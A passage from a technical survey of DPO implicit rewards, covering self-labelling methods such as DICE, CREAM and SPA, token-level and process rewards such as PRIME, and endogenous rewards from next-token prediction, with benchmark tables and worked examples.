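| Half | 0 | 15.9% | 19.1% | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 1,848 |
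| Half | 0.046 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 1,185 |

The length penalty accounts for most of the gain. The plain implicit reward, without the penalty or the original pairs, raised the length-adjusted win rate by only 0.6 points, about as much as continuing DPO on the original data. With the penalty, the gain was 6.2 points. The raw win rate also rose, even though the responses were shorter, so the benchmark's length adjustment doesn't explain all of the improvement.

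The correction also worked better than adding a length penalty to the DPO loss. With that penalty, Chen and colleagues reached 16.3% at best when they trained on the uncorrected pairs.

Mixing in original pairs is meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from better labels. It added 2.6 points without a length penalty, but only 0.1 points with the right penalty. It seems to matter more in round 2. Zephyr's best result without original pairs was 18.9%, in round 1, but it reached 20.7% in round 2 when half the pairs were original. Llama 3 did best when a tenth of the pairs were original, which raised its best result from 26.9% to 27.6%. On Arena-Hard, the gain from mixing in original pairs was within the margin of error for Zephyr, and there was no gain for Llama 3.

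A length penalty can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues warn about correcting one bias at a time, and they extend this warning to a policy's implicit rewards. Chen and colleagues checked the length of DICE's responses but didn't report whether the responses became more confident or more flattering. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so a shift towards something the judge rates highly could raise the scores without improving the responses.

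### Why a policy can improve on its own reward

Write π₀ for the original reference model and π₁ for the model after DPO. The implicit reward is r̂ = β log(π₁/π₀). According to the formula from the first section, the best policy for this reward, with a KL penalty that holds it to π₀, is

π₀ · exp(r̂/β) = π₁.

The policy is already optimal for its own reward. This is true of every language model, however bad, because the reward is defined from the policy. It also depends on keeping the same β and the same reference model, and DICE replaces the reference model with π₁. The best policy for the same reward then becomes

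π₂ = π₁ · exp(r̂/β) / Z = π₁ · (π₁/π₀) / Z.

The new round multiplies the odds between two responses by the same factor as DPO did, which gives the policy that the original reward would have produced with half the β. In the ideal case, the DICE reward in the following round is β log(π₂/π₁), which equals r̂ up to a constant, so the ranking of responses never changes and the policy keeps moving in the same direction.

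The two-response example from the first section shows the effect. The true rewards are 0 for A and 0.2 for B, and β is 0.1.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| After DPO | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.130 | 0.082 |
| After one more round | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.186 | 0.060 |
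| After two more rounds | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.044 |

The extra rounds make the policy worse by the objective DPO was meant to optimize, because they move it too far from the reference model. Its win rate can still go up, because win rates don't include the KL penalty. This improvement, often called sharpening, adds no information about which response is better. If DPO had ranked two responses in the wrong order, the same rounds would make the worse response almost certain.

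DICE doesn't follow this calculation exactly, because its labels record only which response scored higher. Whenever each pair has only one such label, the optimal margin is infinite, so the amount of sharpening depends on how long training runs.

The length penalty offers a simpler explanation of how a model can learn from its own implicit reward. Even a policy that is optimal for r̂ isn't optimal for r̂ − α|y|, so it would still have something to learn. The penalty also adds information from outside the model, namely the developer's judgement that the labels shouldn't favour length. This explanation fits the Zephyr results well, since the reward without the penalty hardly helped. Chen and colleagues don't report the same test for Llama 3.

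A related experiment also gives little support to sharpening alone. Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr with PPO on its own implicit reward. Its length-adjusted win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%, while its raw win rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%. But they didn't tune PPO, so better settings might have improved the results.

Updating the reference model each round may explain part of Llama 3's gain. Continued DPO on the original pairs reached 22.5% with an updated reference model and 21.0% with a fixed one, but updating gave no advantage on Arena-Hard. For Zephyr, both versions collapsed in round 2.

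### What fresh responses add

Chen and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from training on the model's own recent responses. Suppose a model writes a certain bad response 90% of the time, but no preference pair includes it. The DPO loss can fall to zero without making that response less likely, which would leave the best response with a probability of at most 10%. Sampling from the model would quickly produce the bad response, and DPO could lower its probability once it was labelled as rejected.

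The argument holds only if the label is correct, and labels from an implicit reward sometimes aren't. Self-labelling can correct a bad response that was common before DPO if DPO raised its probability only a little, because its implicit reward is then low. But if DPO mistakenly made a bad response common, perhaps one that appeared in no training pair, that increase in probability gives the response a high implicit reward.

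The comparison with grading in words also shows that fresh responses alone don't explain DICE's advantage, so its labels must account for at least some of it. The models trained with those grades also used their own new responses, but their results were well below DICE's. For Llama 3, they were also below those of continued training on the original pairs with a new reference model.

The new pairs also help with losses other than DPO's. After one round on Zephyr, they gave better results than the original pairs with IPO (18.5% against 14.8%), KTO (14.9% against 13.9%) and a hinge loss (15.9% against 13.5%).

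A model could also learn from its own labels because it can rank responses well without being likely to write the good ones, as the Hamiltonian cycle experiment showed. Choosing the best of 16 samples uses some of that ranking ability to select examples for training. Swamy and colleagues found that summaries picked by a DPO reward were better than the policy's average output, which must be true for this explanation to hold.

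### Explicit rewards as labellers

Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit rewards for labelling responses. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, then ran iterative DPO on new prompts, using one reward or the other to label the responses. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4.

| Labels from | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
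|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit reward added 3.8 points over two rounds, and the implicit reward added 1.0. In both cases, almost all of the improvement came in round 1. The results include only one figure per condition and no measure of variation between seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

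These results are closer to DICE's than they look. Lin and colleagues don't mention a length correction, and their implicit labels improved the model by 0.9 points in round 1. DICE without a length correction or original pairs improved Zephyr by 0.6 points. On this evidence, the plain implicit reward is a weak labeller, and DICE works because it adds the length correction and the original pairs. But the explicit reward did much better in Lin and colleagues' experiment, apparently without these additions.

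Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about label accuracy. They trained an explicit reward model on the same data and from the same supervised model as Zephyr, then compared its rewards and Zephyr's implicit rewards with GPT-4o's judgements on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's judgement on 69.8% of pairs and the explicit reward on 62.4%. An outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs matched it on 65.6%.

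The test probably favours the implicit reward, because the pairs came from DICE's own training set. Each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, with scores based on the implicit reward. The test therefore leaves out most pairs whose two responses have similar implicit rewards, but it does not leave out pairs that the other two models score similarly. Randomly chosen pairs would give a fairer comparison.

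Chen and colleagues compared only the labels and didn't train a policy with the explicit reward. The most useful missing experiment is to run DICE with labels from a matched explicit reward model and the same length correction.

### Keeping the labeller separate from the policy

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) compared labeling responses with the policy itself to labeling them with a separate model, which they call a discriminator. They assume the developer can buy a limited number of reliable labels during training. D2PO uses these labels to update the discriminator, which then labels many more of the policy's new responses. The policy trains with DPO on both kinds of label, but the discriminator trains only on the reliable ones.

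They used four artificial tasks with a known true reward:

- including as many words as possible from a list of 30
- using as many different nouns as possible
- writing text that a larger language model finds likely and a smaller one unlikely
- simplifying an arithmetic expression step by step.

In each task, the discriminator was an explicit reward model, a separate DPO model or the policy itself. The first two did about equally well. When the policy labelled its own responses, training failed on the noun and arithmetic tasks and went poorly on the word list, but it gave the best result on the third task.

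A separate DPO model was about as good as an explicit reward model, so the implicit form of the reward can't be the main problem. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training the policy on its own wrong labels damages its ability to judge responses. A separate DPO model avoids this because it never trains on its own labels. The third task may be the exception because its true reward is a difference between two language models' log-probabilities, which is the form of DPO's implicit reward.

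A discriminator that labels new responses also has to stay accurate as the policy changes. An explicit reward model trained once on 50,000 pairs became less accurate as the policy changed, and at some points did little better than chance. Singhal and colleagues therefore tested how quickly each kind of discriminator adapts to new responses. After 50 new labelled pairs, the explicit model's accuracy on similar responses rose from 43% to 57% on the third task, from 48% to 56% on nouns and from 60% to 62% on the word list. The DPO model's accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. They call this evidence initial rather than conclusive, and the models in these tasks had only 125 million parameters.

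The D2PO paper didn't report a test of self-labelling on realistic chat data. On that data, it showed only that D2PO with an explicit discriminator reached a higher reward than the competing methods for the same number of labels. The results on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern.

### Filtering and softening the labels

A developer without a separate labeller can instead rely less on doubtful labels. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the pairs with the largest implicit reward margins. It applies this filter to both the original preference data and pairs that the model generates, and it combines margins from models at different rounds so that the selection doesn't depend on a single model.

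On existing datasets, this selection gave higher win rates than using all the pairs or selecting them by either GPT-4's scores or the reference model's log-probabilities. The advantage held across several models and preference losses. In an analysis of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, selecting pairs by margin also produced the implicit reward that correlated least with response length and most with GPT-4's scores.

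Filtering by margin can discard correctly labelled pairs from the original data, because a small or negative margin may mean either that the label is wrong or that the label is right and the model hasn't learned it yet. On pairs that the model labelled itself, the margin measures only the model's confidence, so confident mistakes pass the filter.

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the pairs but softens the least certain labels. The method, SPA, starts with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. The model then labels pairs of its own responses in three rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. Unlike DICE, SPA always computes the implicit reward relative to the original supervised model, so the reward includes everything the model has learned since then.

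During training, SPA identifies the pairs on which the model is least confident and gives some weight to the opposite label. To make this check less dependent on the model that produced the labels, Kim and colleagues use an extrapolated model. They subtract the reference model's raw token scores from the current model's, multiply the difference by λ, and add the result to the current model's scores. They note that this imitates a model trained with a KL penalty 1 + λ times smaller. This is the same sharpening as in the calculation above, but it is used here to judge pairs, not to generate text. The check still isn't independent, because the extrapolated model is built from the same two models.

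SPA raised the length-adjusted win rate of a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.6% to 15.4%. Kim and colleagues report that this was better than both DPO on all of UltraFeedback's labels and iterative DPO with labels from PairRM, an external reward model. The raw win rate rose by 16.4 points, about twice as much as the length-adjusted one, so part of the gain probably came from longer responses.

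### Checking labels against the previous round

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, measure how far two successive models agree. The current model and the previous one each rank five responses to every prompt by their implicit rewards. The consistency rate C is the average share of response pairs that both models put in the same order. CREAM then trains on

C · L_DPO(y⁺, y⁻) + (1 − C) · L_DPO(y⁻, y⁺),

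where the second term has the labels reversed. This is the same as the loss for a divided vote, with C as the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. Its minimum is at a reward margin of log[C/(1 − C)], which is 1.0 for a consistency of 0.73 and 2.4 for 0.92. CREAM therefore gives each pair a finite target.

The algorithm averages C over all prompts before training, so every pair in a round has the same target. The shared target makes the model more cautious in general but doesn't identify which labels are doubtful, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as learning from consistent pairs and avoiding inconsistent ones. If C fell below 0.5, training would push the model towards the reversed labels.

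They found that successive models often disagree about which response is better, which is why caution is needed. With ordinary self-labelling on Llama 3, successive models agreed on only 39% of response pairs after the first round of preference training. They picked the same best and worst response for 3% of prompts, less than the 5% expected from random rankings of five responses. With CREAM, they agreed on 73% of pairs after the first round and 92% after the second.

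However, a method that changes the model less will make successive models agree more, even if both are wrong. Wang and colleagues did find that CREAM ranked responses more accurately than ordinary self-labelling, but its accuracy was no higher than 70%.

### How errors build up over rounds

Wang and colleagues also ran the longest comparison, with five rounds of preference training on Llama 3. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of multiple-choice questions and school mathematics.

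| Preference training | Ordinary self-labelling | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| Round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| Round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Ordinary self-labelling helped slightly in the first round, but by the fifth the model was 11.7 points worse than before any preference training. With CREAM, performance peaked in the third round and then declined slowly.

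Results with the weaker Llama 2 suggest that wrong labels cause the drop in accuracy. Two rounds of ordinary self-labelling lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%. When an external reward model with access to the correct answers labelled the responses instead, accuracy rose to 59.4%. CREAM reached 50.5%, so it prevented the drop but gained only 1.1 points, compared with 10 points from the better labels.

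These models had an unusually poor starting point because they had been trained on about 3,400 example answers but no preference pairs. The implicit reward in the first round therefore measured only what supervised fine-tuning had changed. A model that has already been through DPO should label its first pairs better.

Chen and colleagues began DICE with such models, but the length-adjusted win rate still fell in a third round, from 20.7% to 14.0% for Zephyr and from 27.6% to 20.6% for Llama 3. They suggest that using new prompts in each round might help. Wang and colleagues did this by dividing their prompts between the rounds, but it wasn't enough to prevent a decline.

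DICE's decline may have causes other than wrong labels. Zephyr collapsed after two rounds of training on the original pairs, which involved no self-made labels, so repeated training on the same data can be enough to damage a model. Chen and colleagues could separate the effects of wrong labels and repeated training by running a third round with the same prompts and responses but labels from a stronger judge.

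## Implicit rewards for single tokens and reasoning steps

Self-labelling uses only the implicit reward of a whole response, but developers can also split that reward into scores for single tokens or reasoning steps. It is less clear whether these scores mean anything, because raters compare whole responses and their preferences contain no direct information about single tokens.

### Token rewards as advantages

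Write r̂ₖ for the k-th token's term in the implicit reward, which is β times the token's log-ratio between policy and reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what this term means in an optimal policy. The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one choice, but here every token is a choice. An unfinished response s then has a value V(s), the highest expected reward that a policy can still reach from there, minus the KL penalty on the remaining tokens. If the reward r comes only at the end, the value is

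V(s) = β log [ average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s ].

For the optimal policy, r̂ₖ is the value after the token minus the value before it. For the last token, the reward replaces the value after it. This difference is an advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better the token is than the policy's average continuation, with the KL penalty included.

Suppose that a model solves a problem in two steps, first choosing method A or B and then writing an answer. The reference model picks each method half the time, and its answer is right 80% of the time after A and 20% after B. A right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 1. The value is then 0.62 at the start, 0.86 after A and 0.30 after B, which gives the optimal policy these implicit rewards:

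| Solution | Method | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.38 |
| A, wrong | +0.24 | −0.86 | −0.62 |
| B, right | −0.32 | +0.70 | +0.38 |
| B, wrong | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

The total depends only on the answer, but the individual terms show that choosing A raised the chance of a right answer and choosing B lowered it.

A token can have a negative term without being wrong. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average term over the reference model's own next tokens is −β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which is negative wherever the policy has changed. Text from the reference model therefore tends to get negative rewards even if it contains no mistakes.

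### What preference data leave open

Many token-level rewards predict the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two of them equivalent if they differ at each token only by Φ(text up to and including the token) − Φ(text before it), for some function Φ. If Φ is zero for finished responses, these differences add up to the same amount for every response to a prompt, so they change neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Each class of equivalent rewards includes one that DPO can express as a log-ratio, but the others in the class predict the preferences equally well, so even unlimited preference data can't show how much the raters cared about each token for its own sake.

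With limited data, the log-ratio itself is uncertain too. The totals for all possible responses would determine the policy, and with it every token's term. But a dataset contains only a few of these responses. Suppose that the only training pair in the example has "A, right" as the chosen solution and "B, wrong" as the rejected one. A second policy picks method A 73% of the time but answers exactly as the reference model does:

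| Solution | Role in the data | Method | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | chosen | +0.38 | 0 | +0.38 |
| A, wrong | none | +0.38 | 0 | +0.38 |
| B, right | none | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| B, wrong | rejected | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |

Both policies give the training pair a margin of 1.0 and a DPO loss of 0.31. They divide the credit differently between the method and the answer, so they assign different rewards to the two solutions outside the data. Comparing "A, right" with "A, wrong" would expose the second policy's mistake.

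### Which tokens get the largest rewards

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs that DPO assigns credit sensibly, using a Pythia 2.8B model trained on Reddit summaries. The correct summary of one post about a job interview mentioned an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. They changed this to 250k for a management position, and the token rewards changed mostly at the two errors. This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of a few examples, and the researchers call for a larger study.

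They also tested the theory by searching for better summaries. If the policy is optimal, its likelihood already accounts for the future reward of an unfinished response, so searching for likely text also means searching for high reward. Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely unfinished responses at each step, raised the win rate by 10 to 15% with five beams. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

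The ranking of important tokens also changes during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the absolute value of each token's implicit reward through an ordinary DPO run. The ranking only gradually approached the final one, and the top 20% of tokens early in training had limited overlap with the top 20% at the end.

Se-DPO multiplies each token's reward in the DPO loss by a credit that changes during training. A small network computes the credit from the size of the token's reward and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. In a separate run that trained only a small adapter, early credits had a correlation of 0.493 with final credits. The top fifth of tokens by early credit and the top fifth by final credit had an overlap of 33.6%, compared with about 20% for random selection.

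Earlier work had found that implicit rewards can be large for punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this noise to the early stage of training, because the ranking later settles. But checkpoints normally become more like the last one as they approach it, so the settling doesn't show that the final ranking is right. Testing that would require comparing the ranking with independent labels for tokens.

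Across the second half of training, a token's reward varied more where the reference model's prediction of the next token was less certain (a rank correlation of 0.86). A large reward is therefore weaker evidence where many different words would fit.

Se-DPO's effect on the policy was mixed. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and labels from the reward model ArmoRM, its win rate was 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.8% and 36.2% for DPO. Its score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, was 6.9, compared with 8.2 for DPO. A version with fixed credits reached 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, so updating the credits seems to matter. None of these results measures whether the token rewards are correct.

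### Step scores from right and wrong answers

A process reward model scores reasoning steps, and training one normally requires a label for each step. Math-Shepherd, for example, estimates whether a step is good by completing the solution several times from that point and checking the final answers. At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 completions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost. (They are a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who proposed HyPO.) They train an implicit reward to distinguish solutions with right final answers from those with wrong ones, then read off the step scores. They can do this with the DPO loss on pairs, or with a cross-entropy loss on single solutions, which is

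- −log σ( r̂(x, y) ) for a right answer
- −log [ 1 − σ( r̂(x, y) ) ] for a wrong answer.

To justify the step scores, they prove that the sum of the token rewards up to any point equals

β log [ average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's completions from that point ].

This is the formula for V with the implicit reward in place of the true one. The proof uses the identity exp(r̂/β) = π/π_ref. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's choices for the next token gives the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, so later tokens drop out. Yuan and colleagues conclude that training on final answers also teaches the model to predict the outcome of an unfinished solution.

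But the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because it only requires that probabilities sum to one. The second policy in the example satisfies it too, even though it gives all the credit to the method. The identity makes a model's step scores consistent with the totals it would give finished solutions, including solutions outside its training data. If those totals are wrong, the step scores can be wrong too.

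The paper also proves that the running total lies between the average and the maximum of r̂ over the possible completions, and argues that the total could therefore be more accurate than labels from sampled completions. This result, too, is about the model's own reward, so it doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the true chance of success.

### Choosing solutions by their weakest step

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, and trained reward models from the same model with β = 0.05. They used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. They gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step.

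The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions and over N = 4, 16 and 64. Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, which both label steps automatically, used the same training data as the implicit rewards.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection (one solution) | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's likelihood, no reward training | 45.8% |
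| AutoPSV | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.8% |
| Best public process reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit reward, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Implicit reward, DPO loss | 50.4% |

The DPO version did better than every model trained on step labels. Math-Shepherd also needed almost 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version of the implicit reward model. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the DPO version, whose average was 50.1% afterwards. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and another training method might have used them better.

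Reward training accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. Selecting solutions by the starting model's likelihood alone provides 6.7 of the 11.3 points gained over a single solution, and leaving the reference model out of the DPO version's scoring didn't consistently reduce accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding solutions with an unusually improbable step.

Best-of-N is also an indirect test of step scores. If the fourth step of a solution is wrong but the seventh gets the lowest score, the reward model may still reject the solution, and the test counts this as a success.

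Training often made the reward models worse at solving problems themselves. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 45.2% of the MATH problems before this training, 25.8% after training with the DPO loss and 46.6% with KTO. DPO gave the best selector but the worst solver, and KTO did the opposite. Similarly, in the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, a model that couldn't produce correct answers had an accurate implicit reward.

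### PRIME and reinforcement learning

To stay accurate as the policy changes, a reward model needs updates during reinforcement learning. For a conventional process reward model, these would require a constant supply of new step labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use an implicit reward instead because it can learn from final answers alone. Their method, PRIME, starts the policy and the reward model from the same language model and repeats these steps:

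1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. The reward model scores every token by its log-ratio and trains on the checked answers with the cross-entropy loss.
3. PRIME adds up the rewards from each token onwards and combines this sum with the reward for the final answer.
4. The policy trains on the result with the PPO loss.

In step 3, PRIME compares each solution with the policy's other solutions to the same problem, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

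The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained model's page, *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, lists an average of 48.9% on mathematics benchmarks, up from 32.2% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without token rewards would have provided part of this gain. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME performed 6.9% better on difficult mathematics than training on final answers alone, and learned 2.5 times as efficiently from its samples. They also found that updating the reward model during training was essential.

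PRIME could achieve such gains with a reward that gives good totals for whole responses, even if it splits them poorly between steps. Without discounting, the sum of the rewards from one token onwards equals the response's total minus the running total before that token. This running total is the same whichever token comes next, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of a basic policy-gradient update, which depends on the response's total, though it can reduce noise.

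*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that summing imperfect step rewards can amplify errors and encourage a policy to repeat steps whose scores are too high. PURE, one method it covers, uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies implicit step rewards outside mathematics, to agents that take a series of actions. It trains the reward with a DPO-style loss on pairs of whole action sequences, treating each action as one step.

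### Prefix values and the search for wrong steps

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested step scores more directly in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They argue that earlier implicit process rewards are used differently from how they are trained, because the loss constrains only the total score for a finished solution, while developers use the scores of unfinished ones.

Their alternative applies the loss at every point in a solution. For the first t tokens, called a prefix, they divide the running total by t to get a score

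v(t) = ( r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂ₜ ) / t.

The loss is the average over all prefixes of

- −log σ( v(t) − m ) if the final answer is right
- −log σ( −v(t) − m ) if it is wrong,

where m is a margin that pushes the two groups apart. Every prefix of a failed solution gets the label "wrong", even if the mistake comes later. The label records only that this continuation failed. Over many solutions, beginnings that usually lead to right answers should get higher scores.

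The difference between successive running totals then gives a score for each token or step. Gao and colleagues treat these differences only as a local training signal and acknowledge that they aren't exact changes in the chance of success. For example, if v(t) stays at 0.5 throughout a solution, the running total still grows by 0.5 with every token.

They trained reward models on solutions from four small supervised models. They tested the reward models on best-of-N selection among new solutions from the same supervised models, and on ProcessBench, which tests whether a reward model can locate the wrong steps in a solution. The table compares the prefix method with an ordinary DPO reward and with Q-RM, an explicit reward model that scores tokens.

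| Language model | Best-of-N accuracy: DPO | Prefix | Q-RM | ProcessBench F1: DPO | Prefix | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

In best-of-N selection, the DPO reward is never more than 1.8 points behind the prefix method. On ProcessBench, it is 6 to 11 points behind with the three smaller models and 3 points behind with the 8-billion-parameter model. So an implicit reward can be nearly as good as another at choosing solutions but much worse at finding errors.

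The ProcessBench solutions also differ in format from the training solutions, which labelled their steps with tags such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Some of the DPO reward's weakness may come from its sensitivity to wording. Labelling the wrong steps in solutions from the supervised models would separate the two explanations.

The choice of reward also affected reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. All methods except PRIME used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several solutions to the same problem.

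| Language model | Final answers only | With DPO token rewards | With prefix values | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

DPO's token rewards and PRIME each helped two models and hurt the other two. Prefix values helped all four, although the larger Llama model gained only 0.1 points. Gao and colleagues gained up to 1.4 more points by also using the reward to update likely tokens that the policy hadn't chosen.

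### Good rankings without good step scores

The clearest evidence that the two abilities differ comes from a small change to the prefix loss. Gao and colleagues trained one version that gave more weight to late prefixes and another that favored early ones, keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Language model | Weighting | Best-of-N accuracy on MATH | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | late prefixes | 46.5 | 37.2 |
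| Qwen3 0.6B | early prefixes | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | late prefixes | 15.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | early prefixes | 14.2 | 35.3 |

For both models, the version that was better at choosing solutions was worse at locating errors. A developer who picked the version with the higher best-of-N accuracy would get less reliable step scores.

So an implicit reward that ranks whole responses well can still score individual steps unreliably. Its totals can be useful for choosing solutions, and adding its token rewards to reinforcement learning may help, but neither use shows that a low-scoring step contains the mistake. Before using the scores to find mistakes, a developer should check them against labelled steps from solutions in the same format as those the model will judge.

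## Preference information in models without preference training, and its transfer between models

When Yuan and colleagues used implicit rewards to choose between solutions to mathematics problems, more than half of the improvement was already available from the likelihood of a model with no reward training. Some of what a reward model knows may therefore come from learning to predict text. There are three claims one could make about this:

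- A model's hidden representations contain information about which responses people prefer, even before preference training.
- Its output probabilities reveal that information.
- Preference training put the information there.

These claims need different evidence. For example, if a small head can rank responses well from a model's hidden representations, that supports the claim about representations, but the model may still assign higher probability to the worse responses.

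### A reward from next-token prediction

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, whose output the paper calls the endogenous reward. The paper derives this reward with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain given examples of behaviour.

Write f(t | s) for the raw score, or logit, that the model gives token t after the text s, and define

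V(s) = log Σ over tokens t of exp f(t | s).

The log-probability of the token is then f(t | s) − V(s). Li and colleagues' method looks for the scores f that maximize the average of f(t | s) − V(s) over the example text. Next-token prediction maximizes the same average, so a trained model's logits are already a solution.

In this framework, a token's logit stands for its own reward plus the value of the text that it leads to. Subtracting that value leaves the token's reward:

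r(t | s) = f(t | s) − V(s, t) = log π(t | s) + V(s) − V(s, t),

where (s, t) is the text after adding the token. When one adds up these rewards over a whole response, the values in the middle cancel:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x) + V(x).

Because the last term depends only on the prompt, the endogenous reward ranks complete responses to that prompt exactly as the model's likelihood does. Chen and colleagues found that likelihood rankings were close to chance on most preference datasets, both before and after DPO.

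The derivation assumes that the writers of the training text were close to optimal for the reward one wants to recover. For text from the internet, this means assuming that common responses are good. A widespread misconception could then get a higher reward than a correct answer that few people give. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit the patterns it has learned.

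They also prove that the preference probabilities predicted by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most Hε/2, where H is the number of tokens in a response and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for responses of 200 tokens the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01, which means the model must predict every token's probability to within about 1%. The "true" preferences in the theorem are those of the people who wrote the text, who may want something different from the people who rate responses.

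### The endogenous reward on RM-Bench

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, the benchmark in which style doesn't indicate which response is better. The generative verifier in the table is the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asked whether the response is good.

| Reward | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
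| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (explicit) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B (implicit) | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 63.8 |

They suggest, based on this evidence, that a separate reward modelling stage may become unnecessary. But the endogenous reward leads Skywork by only 0.1 points, and that lead comes entirely from the small chat category. On the other three categories, Skywork averages 70.3 and the endogenous reward 67.0.

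The result also seems too good for a plain likelihood score. When Liu and colleagues scored DPO policies by likelihood on the same benchmark, accuracy was between 45% and 54%. The two studies used different language models, but they also used different formulas. Li and colleagues reason that early tokens influence later ones, so in their tests they multiply the k-th token's reward by 0.93^(k−1), or by 0.03 once that factor falls below 0.03, before adding up the rewards. In a response of 200 tokens, the first 20 then have 59% of the total weight. The discount also removes most of the disadvantage of long responses, since 400 tokens have only 1.3 times the total weight of 200.

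With these weights, the values V in the middle of the response no longer cancel, and next-token prediction doesn't determine them. Adding the same number to every logit at one position doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss, but it changes V at that position and therefore the discounted reward. The score that did well on RM-Bench is therefore only loosely connected to the one in the proof. Running the benchmark without discounting would show how much of the accuracy depends on the discount.

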